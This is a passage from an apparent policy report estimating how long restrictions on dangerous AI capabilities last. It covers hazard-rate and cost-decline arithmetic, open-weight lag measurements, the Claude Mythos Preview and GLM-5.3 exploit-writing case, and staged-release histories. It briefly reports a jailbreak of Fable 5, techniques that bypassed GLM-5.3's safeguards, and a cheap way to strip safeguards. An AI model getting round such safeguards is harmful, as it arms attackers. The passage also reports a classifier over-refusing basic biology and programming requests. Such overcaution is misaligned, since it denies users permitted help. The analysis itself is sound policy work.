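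*The Silk Cycle in China and its Migration* (Zanier, 2020) dates the start of Chinese silk cultivation to about 4000 BCE or earlier, but nobody knows when the secrecy began. Emigrants had taken the craft to Korea by the end of the third century BCE, and Japan had it by the third century CE. In the university's account, a princess supposedly smuggled silkworm eggs to Khotan, a kingdom on the edge of the Taklamakan desert, around 440. Silkworms, which eat mulberry leaves, may have reached the region earlier, because the archaeologist Aurel Stein found mulberry trunks at a site there that was abandoned in the third century.

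The story usually ends in Constantinople in about 550, when monks are said to have brought silkworm eggs to the emperor Justinian. Wu's *Mapping Byzantine Sericulture in the Global Transfer of Technology* finds no solid evidence that the Byzantines produced silk before the eleventh century. One early account implies that the moths broke out of their cocoons, which leaves fibre for spinning but no continuous thread, so even if the story is true, the Byzantines may have had only an inferior version of the capability. Specialists whom Metcalfe quotes on History.com doubt the story, while Zanier believes it but thinks the attempt failed or continued only with difficulty. The possible end dates for the restriction span about twelve centuries.

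According to Zanier, the slow growth of mulberry trees may have hindered the spread of silk production more than secrecy did. In the dry summers west of China, growers had to wait six to eight years before they could safely pick a tree's leaves in quantity, and about twenty more for it to reach full size. They also believed that their silkworms degenerated, so that they needed fresh eggs from abroad every few years. If silk production spread slowly for these reasons, its history is weak evidence of how long a government can keep a secret.

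### Adding up the ways to fail

To estimate how long a new restriction will last, a planner first has to specify the capability, the actor and the starting date. The planner then lists the ways that actor could get the capability and gives each a *hazard rate*, the chance per unit of time that the restriction fails in that way, given that it has held until then. If the ways are independent, the total hazard rate is the sum of these rates.

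Suppose a company withholds an AI model and wants to know how long its rivals will go without the same ability. The following rates are illustrative, not estimates for any real model. Independent rediscovery has a rate of 0.6 a year. A leak, through a thief or an insider, has a rate of 0.2. Copying, in which a rival learns from products or outputs that the company has released, has a rate of 0.5. Repeal, in which the company changes its mind, has a rate of 0.2. The total is 1.5 a year, and

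*chance of still holding after t years* = e^(−1.5*t*)

The median duration is the time at which this chance falls to one half:

ln 2 / 1.5 ≈ 0.46 years, or about 5.5 months

The rate can be above 1 because it measures how quickly restrictions fail, not the probability that they will. At a rate of 1.5 a year, a restriction has a 78 per cent chance of failing within twelve months.

The spread around the median is wide. This restriction has a 10 per cent chance of failing within 26 days and a 22 per cent chance of lasting more than a year. The sum is also a quick way to check whether a precaution is worth its cost. If the company could prevent every leak, the sum would fall to 1.3 and the median would rise by less than a month, to 6.4 months, because rivals would still be rediscovering and copying the capability.

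Real rates are hard to find. The task force's guess of five years on average implies a rate of 0.2 a year, or an 18 per cent chance of failure in the first year, so its advice not to count on more than a year seems cautious but reasonable. For scientific research, Clancy, in *How common is independent discovery?*, draws on counts of new keywords in papers and thinks it plausible that about 2 to 3 per cent of new ideas have more than one independent discoverer in the same year. That figure is probably too low for a secret, because researchers usually stop looking for a result once it is published, and secrecy removes that reason to stop.

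Ablon's data on flaws provide a test of the assumption that the rate stays constant. An average life of 6.9 years means a rate of about 0.145 a year. At that rate, a quarter of the flaws would have become public within 2.0 years and three quarters within 9.6 years. The measured figures were 1.5 and 9.5 years, so the assumption fits these data fairly well, though somewhat more flaws became public early than it predicts.

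Ablon also gives a rediscovery rate of 5.7 per cent a year, much lower than 0.145, partly because it is counted differently. The 5.7 per cent is the median share of the group's current stock, including newly found flaws, that others made public during each year. The same method gave 0.87 per cent over 90-day periods, less than a quarter of the yearly figure, so anyone borrowing a rate should check how its author measured it.

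A constant rate works badly when the actor has to build something first. A rate fitted to the atomic bomb's four years would give the Soviet Union a 16 per cent chance of testing a bomb within a year of the American test, when it had no plutonium. In such cases the planner should estimate the minimum building time and apply the rate only after that.

The other weak assumption is that the events that could end a restriction are independent. A partial leak makes rediscovery easier, and a company that hears of a rival's progress may publish its own result. Adding the rates therefore overestimates how long the restriction will last.

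### Waiting for the price to fall

Sometimes the method is public and money is the main obstacle. The wait then follows from the same arithmetic as the delay from chip controls. If replication costs *C* today, the cost falls by a factor *r* each year, and the actor's budget is *B*, the wait is

*t* = ln(*C*/*B*) / ln *r*

If a capability costs $1 billion to replicate and an actor has $10 million, the cost has to fall a hundredfold before the actor can replicate it. That takes 2 years at *r* = 10 and about 4.2 years at *r* = 3. These inputs are illustrative as well, but people have tried to measure *r*.

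OpenAI's GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in computing to train in 2020. Bernardi and colleagues recount that two years later the company Mosaic offered the same performance for a tenth of that, which means the cost fell by a factor of about 3.2 a year. GPT-2, an older and smaller model, cost about $43,000 to train in 2019. Willison (2026) quotes the developer of a free training program, who beat GPT-2's score in January 2026 for about $73, a fall by a factor of about 2.5 a year. At this slower rate, the wait in the example would be five years.

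*The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates that better algorithms cut the price of using a model of given ability by a factor of about 3 a year, after removing the effects of cheaper hardware and stronger competition. This supports *r* = 3 only indirectly, because the estimate doesn't cover the cost of training.

Individual rates vary widely around all these averages. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimated how much more capable models became each year for the same amount of training computation. Its estimates ranged from 0.1 to 1.6 units on its scale, with a median of about 0.4. Rates measured over short intervals are especially unreliable. If a fivefold saving between two models released a month apart were repeated every month for a year, the total saving would be 5^12, or about 244 million-fold.

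The rate of progress may also depend on the size of the training run, so a rate measured on small runs may be wrong for large ones. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) cites an earlier estimate that better algorithms gave a 22,000-fold gain over ten years, but reports that the gain could be as little as 20-fold for very small runs. Hardware improved about 32-fold over a similar period. Combined with that improvement, the larger figure gives an *r* of 3.8 and a wait of 3.4 years in the example, while the smaller gives an *r* of 1.9 and a wait of 7.1 years.

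The same paper attributes 72 per cent of the algorithmic gain, on a logarithmic scale and at 2023 levels of computing, to replacing an older network design with the *transformer*, which today's language models use. Most of the rest came from a better balance between model size and the amount of data. If progress comes in jumps like these, the formula overestimates the wait when a jump arrives early and underestimates it when none arrives.

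If the actor's budget grows by a factor of *b* each year, the wait becomes ln(*C*/*B*) / (ln *r* + ln *b*). An actor who starts with $10 million and doubles its spending every year waits 2.6 years at *r* = 3 instead of 4.2. The formula fails when the actor lacks something money cannot buy. A falling price does not help a developer if no supplier will sell it chips, or a team that lacks the skill to use them.

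Most restrictions face both risks, and whichever comes first ends them. At *r* = 3, the actor with $10 million could replicate the capability after 4.2 years. If a leak, at a rate of 0.2 a year, were the only other way to get it, the restriction would have a 43 per cent chance of holding until then. If all four ways were open, at a total rate of 1.5 a year, the chance would be about one in 500, and the falling price would hardly affect how long the restriction lasted.

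### Revising the estimate

New evidence arrives while a restriction is running. A simple way to use it is to treat each starting rate as if it came from a certain amount of past observation. Suppose the planner gives the four illustrative rates a weight of two years. The rate of 0.6 for rediscovery then counts as 1.2 rediscoveries in two years, and

*new rate* = (*assumed failures* + *observed failures*) / (*assumed years* + *observed years*)

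After six months in which nothing happens, the rediscovery rate falls to 1.2 / 2.5, or 0.48. The other rates fall in proportion, so the total drops from 1.5 to 1.2 and the median time remaining is 6.9 months.

A near miss counts as a fraction of a failure. Suppose that during those six months the company's guards catch an employee copying the model, and the planner thinks that half of such attempts would succeed. The tally for leaks rises from 0.4 to 0.9, and the rate becomes 0.36 instead of 0.16. The median time remaining is then 5.9 months, a month less than after six months without an incident. The one-half figure is a guess, and a planner who has no idea how many attempts went unnoticed should use a higher one.

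If a rival succeeds instead, the restriction has failed against that rival but still holds against everyone else. The rediscovery rate rises to 2.2 / 2.5, or 0.88, because the problem was easier than it seemed. A second organisation can now suffer a theft, release a product for others to copy, or publish, so if it is as careful as the first, the rates for leaks, copying and repeal all double. The total rate becomes 2.32 and the median time remaining 3.6 months, about half of what it would have been. More of that reduction comes from the second holder than from the new evidence about difficulty. Anthropic and OpenAI are in this position with the cryptographic weaknesses that they found separately.

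This kind of averaging assumes that conditions stay roughly the same, and for software flaws they recently changed. Willy Tarreau, a developer quoted by Willison (2026), recalls that the Linux security list received two or three reports a week about two years earlier. By April 2026 it was getting five to ten a day, most of them correct. Each day it also received reports of the same flaws from different people, "something that never happened before". The Linux maintainer Greg Kroah-Hartman sees duplicates within the few days it takes to merge a fix. Bagnall (2026), in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, estimates that Samba, a file-sharing program, receives more than one report for perhaps a third of its valid security flaws.

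*AI is Breaking Two Vulnerability Cultures*, a blog post by Jeff Kaufman, describes a flaw that two researchers reported independently, nine hours apart. At Ablon's rate of 0.87 per cent per 90 days, the chance that a second person would find a given flaw within nine hours is about one in 28,000. Together with the reports from Linux and Samba, this case is strong evidence that the old rate no longer applies to flaws that AI tools can find, even though people tend to write about striking coincidences and the flaws in Ablon's sample may have been harder to find. If a planner kept averaging old and new data, the estimate would take years to reflect the change. It is better to discard the data from before the change and use only the few months since, with a much wider range around the estimate.

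## How fast restricted AI capabilities have reached open-weight models

The spread of withheld AI capabilities is better documented than that of most older secrets, because evaluators give closed and open-weight models the same tests every few months. From the results they calculate a *lag*, which is how long a class of models takes to match the capability of the best closed models. Recent estimates of the open-weight lag range from three to ten months. About five months after Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview, an open-weight model appeared that was nearly as good at one of its most worrying skills.

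### How to measure a lag

Suppose closed models first reach a score *x* on date *t*_closed(*x*), and open-weight models first reach it on date *t*_open(*x*). Then

*lag at x* = *t*_open(*x*) − *t*_closed(*x*)

A single test soon becomes too easy to separate the best models, so evaluators combine several. The research organisation Epoch AI merges many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) does something similar in CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), using a method inspired by the statistics of exam marking. On its scale, a gain of 400 points multiplies a model's odds of solving a task by ten:

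*odds of success* ∝ 10^(*ability*/400)

If one model has an even chance at a task, a model 400 points below it has one chance in eleven.

The choice of starting date can change the measured lag by months. Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model that the Chinese developer Moonshot released on 20 April 2026, scored 151.6 on Epoch's index. OpenAI's GPT-5, released on 7 August 2025, had scored 150.0, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released on 18 November 2025, had scored 153.5. The lag is more than eight months if counted from GPT-5's release, but five if counted from the day before Gemini 3 Pro's release. Epoch's 2026 average uses the later kind of date, the last day on which the best closed model scored no higher than the open-weight one. Counting from the earlier kind gives a lag closer to the duration of a restriction.

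Evaluators also have to decide how closely an open-weight model must match a closed one to count as having caught up. For its 2026 average, Epoch randomly resampled the benchmark results many times and recalculated the scores. It counted an open-weight model as having caught up if it beat the closed model in at least 5 per cent of these trials. That rule gave an average lag of four months, whereas requiring the open-weight model to score higher outright would have given six.

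The measured gap between open-weight and closed models also depends on the choice of tests. On SWE-Bench Verified, a public set of software repairs, CAISI scored the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.2 at 75.3 per cent and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 81.0. On PortBench, an unpublished CAISI test of rewriting programs in another language, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7 and GPT-5.5 scored 78.0. The gap may be smaller on the public test partly because scores there are close to the maximum. But developers can also train for a public test, and Epoch cites evidence that open-weight models do worse than closed ones on private benchmarks. Epoch therefore thinks its estimate of the lag may be too low. The estimate also leaves out closed models that were never released.

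### What evaluators have found

| Measure | Models covered | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, general index | January 2023 to October 2025 | 3.5 months on average |
| Epoch AI, general index | January to May 2026 | 4 months, or 6 under the stricter rule |
| CAISI, overall ability | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | 6 months |
| CAISI, hacking | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | 4 months |
| AISI, hacking | January to September 2025 | 6 to 10 months |
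| AISI, hacking | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, hacking index | GLM-5.3, October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

Epoch's headline figure for the average lag of open-weight models was three months in October 2025 and four months by May 2026. The increase is weak evidence that open-weight models fell further behind, because the October figure has a 90 per cent interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months and Epoch changed its counting rule between the two estimates.

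The British institute AISI found that the lag in hacking had narrowed. It used 70 short tasks and several *cyber ranges*, simulated networks in which a model must carry out a long attack on its own. On the short tasks, GLM-5.2 matched closed models four months older. On the main range, "The Last Ones", it got about as far as a closed model released nearly seven months earlier. AISI considers the range result weaker evidence because it has fewer ranges than tasks. A model may also stall on a range because it loses track of a long plan, even if it has the hacking skill for the next step. AISI made no special effort to get the best out of the open-weight models, so the true lag may be slightly shorter.

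Open-weight models' lag in hacking is not consistently shorter or longer than their lag in other skills. CAISI put GLM-5.2 closer to the leaders in hacking than overall, while Epoch AI's figures show a longer lag in hacking than in general. The two organisations used different tests and models. Epoch's findings page, *Open-weight models*, also reports a lag of about seven months in following photographs of furniture assembly. The forum post *How far do open weights trail the frontier* found that Epoch's index and another popular index give noticeably different histories of the lag. A planner should use a lag measured on the restricted ability and allow a margin of a few months either way.

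### The wait after GPT-3 and GPT-4

OpenAI described GPT-3 in May 2020. Nearly two years later, Meta offered researchers OPT-175B, a model of the same size that Meta considered comparable to GPT-3. In July 2022, an international group of researchers released BLOOM, another model of that size, for anyone to download. One of the Llama models that leaked in early 2023 beat GPT-3 on most tests, though it was less than a tenth of the size.

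GPT-4 came out in March 2023. Epoch AI counts the Chinese model DeepSeek-V2 as having caught up about 14 months later, scoring 125 on Epoch's index against GPT-4's 126. Epoch's average lag for a period that includes GPT-4 was only three and a half months, because the average covers every level of the index and open-weight models reached some levels very soon after closed ones. In mid-2024 the gap closed temporarily when Meta's Llama 3.1-405B matched the score of the best closed model.

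Open-weight models can take much longer to match an unusually large advance than the average lag suggests. A planner who relied on the average in 2023 would have expected them to match GPT-4 much sooner than they did. This matters for planning restrictions because developers are most likely to withhold a model after such an advance.

### From Mythos Preview to GLM-5.3

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and limited it to Project Glasswing, a programme for defensive use (Chmura, 2026, *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk*). Anthropic's main worry was the model's skill at writing *exploits*, programs that use a flaw to attack a system. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model could turn a flaw into a working component of an attack, then join several components into a complete attack.

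OpenAI's GPT-5.5, a closed model released sixteen days later, on 23 April, matched part of this ability. CAISI tested both models on 285 difficult hacking puzzles with the developers' outer safeguards switched off, and GPT-5.5 scored 70.5 per cent to Mythos Preview's 65.6. Mythos Preview remained better at writing exploits, scoring 57.2 to GPT-5.5's 40.7 on ExploitBench. This public test from Carnegie Mellon University uses 41 known flaws in the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. The Decoder's *New benchmark shows Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5 can develop real browser exploits* also describes a wide lead for Mythos, but at a much higher cost.

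Anthropic's lead grew in May. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview completed the range "The Last Ones" in six of ten attempts, and a second range, which no model had finished before, in three of ten. On 23 June, *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (Axios, 2026) reported that OpenAI's specialised GPT-5.5-Cyber had beaten Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, on key benchmarks. Anthropic's lead over its nearest closed rival was therefore eleven weeks or less.

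Open-weight models still trailed in July. Moonshot released Kimi K3 through its own service on 16 July and planned to publish the weights by the 27th. In a joint assessment by UK AISI / CAISI (2026), it completed the cyber range "The Last Ones" once in ten attempts. The range has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. On average, Kimi K3 reached step 17, GLM-5.2 reached step 11, and the best American models reached step 28.5. The range is easier than a real company's network because nobody defends it and triggering an alarm has no consequences for the attacker. On ExploitBench, the most serious result is running commands of the attacker's choice on the target. The strongest models achieved this for about half of the 41 flaws, and Kimi K3 achieved it for none.

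The Chinese company Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August. It held back the weights for two weeks of safety work, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), which would put their release at about 28 August. They were public by 29 September, when Anthropic published its own tests of the model. In Z.ai's results, which Baptista and Chen reported for Reuters, GLM-5.3 was level with Mythos 5 at finding flaws (84.5 per cent against 83.8) but well behind on ExploitBench (54.4 per cent against 78.0).

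Mythos Preview, the model that Anthropic first withheld, is the fairer comparison for measuring the restriction. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) makes that comparison for Anthropic, and *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) relays the counts. GLM-5.3 built a complete browser exploit in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56, a difference that could easily be chance. On 100 tasks that required taking full control of other programs, GLM-5.3 succeeded in 4 per cent and Mythos Preview in 6. GLM-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model from February, had managed none.

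A researcher at Anthropic also left GLM-5.3 to work for a day on a local copy of a popular browser in an isolated test system, and spent less than an hour supervising it. The model found several previously unknown flaws and combined them into a web page that could read files from a visitor's computer.

Anthropic competes with Z.ai and used these results to criticise Z.ai's weak safeguards, so independent figures are useful. CAISI had scored Mythos Preview at 57.2 on ExploitBench, close to the 54.4 that Z.ai reported for GLM-5.3. The two organisations ran the test differently but got similar scores for GLM-5.2, 21.4 and 24.4. These figures support Anthropic's finding of near parity on browser exploits.

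Other evidence suggests that GLM-5.3 was less capable across hacking as a whole:

- CAISI's own assessment of 17 September, which Fasano and colleagues cite, ranked GLM-5.3 as the most capable open-weight model at hacking. That ranking does not put it level with Mythos Preview.
- The security firm Irregular found that it could complete 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). That was Irregular's best result for an open-weight model.
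- Japan's AI Safety Institute found its skill at developing exploits more than double its predecessor's, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).
- Epoch AI put it six to seven months behind closed models on its hacking index. Counting back from August, that is the level of January or February, before Mythos Preview.

Epoch AI's hacking index, described in *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped*, combines about fifteen benchmarks, so a model with strong results on browser exploits can still rank lower on the index. If the restricted capability was writing browser exploits about as often as Mythos Preview, the restriction ended when GLM-5.3's weights were released, but it may have lasted longer if the capability was everything Mythos Preview could do in hacking.

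### When each kind of actor got the capability

| Actor | Evidence | Days after 7 April |
|---|---|---|
| Rival American company, hacking puzzles | GPT-5.5 released, 23 April | 16 |
| Rival American company, Mythos-level hacking | GPT-5.5-Cyber ahead of Mythos 5, by 23 June | At most 77 |
| Rival Chinese company, browser exploits | GLM-5.3 announced, 14 August | At most 129 |
| Criminal group able to rent servers, browser exploits | GLM-5.3 weights due, about 28 August | About 143 |
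| Lone individual using only a gaming computer | No comparable model small enough | At least 242 so far |

These counts start at Anthropic's announcement, so the true durations are somewhat longer. The dates for the rival companies are also late, because each company had a working model before outsiders heard of it. A state that can call on its country's AI developers may get the capability as soon as they do.

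When the criminal group gains a capability depends more on when the weights are released than on the published model's safeguards. Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get round GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64 to 100 per cent of simulated tests, but the same techniques failed against the safeguarded Claude models they tested. Vonk estimates that removing the safeguards altogether costs about $1,200. By July, four publicly available closed models could complete "The Last Ones", so for many would-be attackers the remaining obstacle was developers' control over how their models were used.

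GLM-5.3 is too large for a home computer. Its model page, Z.ai's *GLM-5.3* (2026), lists 753 billion weights, which would fill about 750 gigabytes at one byte each. A top gaming card holds about 32 gigabytes. Someone working alone can rent a suitable machine, so the last row of the table applies only to a person who can't afford to rent or doesn't want to leave a record with a supplier. In 2025 Epoch AI found that models small enough for consumer hardware matched the best closed models within a year. If that pattern holds for hacking, a comparable model would run on a gaming computer by April 2027.

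### How the capability spread

Published methods help every developer. Once Anthropic had announced that a model could write complete exploits, other developers knew this was possible, and public tests such as ExploitBench let them measure their progress. GLM-5.3 also shows how quickly a developer can add a skill to an existing model. It scored more than twice as high on ExploitBench as GLM-5.2, which Z.ai had released 59 days earlier. Both were built on the same base model, and Z.ai attributes every improvement to *post-training*, the later stage in which a model practises particular kinds of task.

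Z.ai wrote that hacking ability had developed "faster than we expected" as it increased this training. Axios reports that the company had also trained the model on hacking tasks to make it better at finding flaws. Either way, matching Mythos Preview on browser exploits did not require a new base model, which is usually expensive.

The computation needed to train a model of a given ability has also fallen. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 took 2.1 × 10^25 arithmetic operations to train. DeepSeek-V3 scored higher 21 months later with 3.4 × 10^24, about a sixth as many. The computation needed to match GPT-4 therefore fell by a factor of at least 2.8 a year, close to the *r* of 3 in the earlier examples. The cost fell faster because chips also got cheaper. This leads to Pilz and colleagues' access effect, in which more developers can afford a given capability each year. Any one of them can publish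 the weights.

Other comparisons are harder to explain by more efficient training alone. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 came within two points of GPT-5 on Epoch AI's index less than six months after GPT-5's release, with about an eleventh of the estimated training computation. At that pace, the computation needed to reach a given score would fall about 170-fold a year, far faster than any broad measure of progress. Epoch calls its estimate of GPT-5's training computation speculative. Moonshot may have trained for the public benchmarks, and it may also have learned from stronger models.

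*Distillation* is the most direct way to learn from a stronger model. A developer sends the stronger model many questions, collects the answers, often with the reasoning that led to them, and trains its own model to produce similar answers. The stronger model has already done the compute-intensive work of finding answers, so the new model can learn from far fewer attempts. In January 2025 DeepSeek trained several small models on about 800,000 examples, most of them written by its own model R1. One of them beat OpenAI's o1-mini, then four months old, on several tests.

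Distillation trains one model on another's outputs, so securing the weights doesn't prevent it, but limiting who can use the model does help. Only selected organisations could use Mythos Preview, so outsiders had little of its output to train on. A Z.ai model still came close to it on browser exploits. That model may have learned from closed models that the public could use, but it isn't possible to tell from its test scores how much of its skill came from them.

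People also carry methods between companies, as Slater and the laser builders did. In 2021 several of GPT-3's creators left OpenAI and founded Anthropic, which released its first Claude model in March 2023, on the same day OpenAI released GPT-4. New employees bring tacit knowledge, such as which experiments failed. The effect of this knowledge on the lag is hard to separate from the effects of the other channels, because companies that hire experienced staff also read the papers and study rivals' products.

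Cheaper computing then lets more people use the finished model. AISI compared pairs of models by list price on tasks that both always solved. Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 a task, about 45 times the $0.28 for DeepSeek V4-Pro, which was released five months later. Some of that difference comes from the developers' profit margins. Attacks cost more, but a small group could still afford them. Epoch AI reports that GLM-5.3 turned published fixes for the Firefox browser into working exploits for about $1,000 each.

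### What could change the lag

The lag depends on technical progress and on whether developers release their models' weights. The restriction on Mythos Preview held against criminal groups until a rival, Z.ai, had caught up on exploits and released its weights. Z.ai took at most 129 of the roughly 143 days to catch up, then waited 14 days to release the weights. If it had never released them, the best open-weight model in its comparison would have been one that scored 32.2 per cent on ExploitBench, well short of Mythos Preview.

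Some developers that publish weights already keep their strongest models closed. Alibaba, for example, offered Qwen3-Max only through its own service. If more did so, the open-weight lag would lengthen even if Chinese companies stayed just as close behind American ones. But a single release is enough to end a restriction. Suppose that *n* developers can build a dangerous model and each independently has a probability *p* of publishing it:

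*chance that at least one publishes* = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

If four developers each have an even chance of releasing a model with a restricted capability, and they decide independently, the chance that at least one releases it is 94 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for a single developer. These probabilities are illustrative, and real developers watch one another, so one company's decision to withhold might persuade the rest. A rule that covered every leading open-weight developer would still delay release much more than one company's restraint.

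A shortage of computing power would also lengthen the lag, especially for abilities that need a larger base model. It would matter less for abilities that a developer can add by post-training, as Z.ai did. If developers kept strong models internal, distillation would be harder, but outsiders would have less warning of new abilities.

Weight theft could cut the lag to days, as the Llama leak did. Releasing a closed model widely could also shorten it by giving rivals more output to learn from. Better post-training methods would help followers most when they already have a capable base model, as several did by late 2026.

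AISI warned that its estimate did not predict how soon open-weight models would match the unusually large advances of April 2026. Based on GLM-5.3, a planner facing a similar advance could reasonably prepare for the narrow skill to spread within five months, and treat any further delay before the wider ability spreads as extra time.

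## Deciding whether and how long to withhold model weights

In Anthropic's tests, GLM-5.3 was nearly as good as Mythos Preview at writing browser exploits, so criminal groups could get that capability once Z.ai published the weights. By Z.ai's figures, GLM-5.3 was still well behind the newer Mythos 5 at writing exploits. A developer with a dangerous new model has roughly five options, which this table lists from most closed to most open.

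| Option | Whom it delays | Main ways round it | Can the developer undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use only | Everyone outside the company | Theft, rediscovery | Yes |
| Access for vetted partners | Everyone else | Theft, rediscovery, a careless or dishonest partner | Yes, by ending access |
| Public access with safeguards | People who cannot get past the safeguards | Tricking the model, distillation | Partly, since rivals keep any outputs they have saved |
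| Weights after a delay | Anyone without early access, until the release date | Theft, rediscovery, an early leak | Only before the release |
| Weights at once | People who cannot afford to run the model | Cheaper or rented computers | No |

A developer can always move down this table later, but it cannot move back up once it has published the weights. This is a reason to start near the top when the danger is uncertain. However, if a model stays inside one company, outsiders get no warning of what is coming, and defenders cannot use the model.

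### GPT-2 and the students who copied it

OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could write several fairly coherent paragraphs, in February 2019, but published only the smallest version, with 124 million weights. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019) explains that the company feared people would use the larger versions to write fake news, impersonate others by email and automate abuse on social media. OpenAI released a version with 355 million weights in May, one with 774 million in August and the full model, with 1.5 billion, in November.

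By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, but nobody had published a full-size model. Some developers of similar models had also adopted staged releases. An independent researcher, Connor Leahy, announced that he would publish his copy in defiance of OpenAI. He changed his mind after talking to the company and other researchers, according to CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University.

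Late that month two master's students at Brown University published a full-size model anyway. In *OpenGPT-2*, Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues reported that the students had never worked on language models and that the computing would have cost about $50,000 at cloud prices. The students adapted the code of a similar model, Grover, and rebuilt the training data by collecting web pages that Reddit users had recommended. Their model predicted text about as well as OpenAI's on most standard tests. Tacit knowledge was only a small obstacle, though *Replicating GPT2–1.5B*, a first-hand account of another replication, describes faults in Google's AI chips and software that no manual covered and that the author had to resolve by trial and error.

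The restriction therefore lasted about six months against anyone who could download the students' model, rather than the nine that OpenAI's timetable suggests. OpenAI used the time to have outsiders study the risks. Readers rated the credibility of the full model's text at 6.91 out of 10, compared with 6.72 for text from the version released in August. This small difference made OpenAI more willing to publish. The company also built a program that detected the full model's text about 95 per cent of the time, which it considered too unreliable to use alone. By November it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Withholding the last version probably prevented little harm, since the previous one was nearly as convincing, but the staged release let OpenAI find that out before it published the full model.

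### Copies in other people's hands

By 3 March 2023, somebody had leaked the full weights of Meta's Llama model by posting a link on the forum 4chan. Meta asked websites to remove copies, but people had already shared the file widely, and within days hobbyists were running the smallest version on laptops. In July, Meta published the weights of Llama's successor, Llama 2, for almost anyone to use.

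Stability AI had a similar experience with its image generator, Stable Diffusion, in 2022. It first let people use the model on its own servers and planned to publish the weights later. According to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), the weights leaked 12 days after the hosted release began.

Meta gave the weights to every researcher it approved, so the restriction depended on the least careful of them. Anthropic's partners use the Mythos models through a hosted service and never receive the weights. A dishonest partner could still misuse the service or save its outputs, but Anthropic might notice and could close the account.

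### Z.ai's two weeks

Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights in August 2026 to test and strengthen the model's safeguards. Gabriel Wagner, a researcher at the Beijing consultancy Concordia AI, told Baptista and Chen that he knew of no earlier case in which a Chinese developer had publicly cited safety as its reason for delaying open weights. Meanwhile, Z.ai gave selected security partners access. It also added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and trained the model to refuse malicious tasks. Z.ai released the weights on 28 August, as the German site KIberblick reported in *GLM-5.3*.

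Most of this work protected only Z.ai's own service. Axios reported that the company acknowledged it could not control how people modified or used the model after release. The licence lets Z.ai demand a security review from companies that sell access to the model and have revenue above $10 billion (as the Italian site noze explains in its own *GLM-5.3*), but a criminal group has no reason to comply.

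The two weeks were more useful as a head start for the security partners. But Z.ai gave up some of that head start by publishing the weights of a smaller version, GLM-5.3 Flash, before the main model's were due, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. How much the early release mattered depends on how well Flash can hack, which Z.ai's tests of the main model do not measure.

Since then the weights have spread too far for anyone to recall them. Z.ai's page for the model, *GLM-5.3*, later listed about 410,000 downloads in a month and 40 versions made by other people, 37 of them compressed to run on less hardware. Some people downloaded it more than once, so the number of users is probably lower.

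### Eighteen days without Fable 5

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released one model in two forms. Claude Fable 5, for the general public, had strong safeguards against use in hacking. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to vetted partners. Three days later the US government ordered the company to suspend access to both for all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States and those on Anthropic's staff. The order was the first known US use of export controls against a particular frontier AI model, according to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*.

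Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone's access to Fable 5 that evening. Its other models stayed available. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company objected that the government's letter gave no details of the security concern, and that the same standard would stop nearly all new releases across the industry.

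The order followed a report by researchers at Amazon, who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards (a *jailbreak*). They used it to get the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), weaker models such as GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7 could find the same flaws, and every model Anthropic tested could write the same demonstration. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this conclusion, but others can easily repeat the comparison, and the company worked through the evidence with Amazon and the government.

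Anthropic trained a new *classifier*, a smaller AI system that checks requests and blocks dangerous ones, and it stopped the reported technique more than 99 per cent of the time. On 26 June the government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, cited Anthropic's agreement to look for security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the controls. Fable 5 returned on 1 July, but the new classifier blocked more harmless requests. *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that some users complained that it refused basic biology questions and restricted ordinary programming.

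If Anthropic's comparison is right, the order did not prevent anyone from getting the ability described in Amazon's report, because attackers could have used another model. The order gave Anthropic time to fix the safeguards, but it also deprived defenders of Mythos 5 for at least two weeks. It also showed how fast a government can withdraw a model that people can reach only through its developer. A similar order against an open-weight model might stop American websites from offering it, but would not affect copies people already had.

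### When one developer can decide for all

If six developers hold a dangerous capability and each independently has a 20 per cent chance of releasing it within a year, the chance that none of them does is

0.8^6 ≈ 0.26

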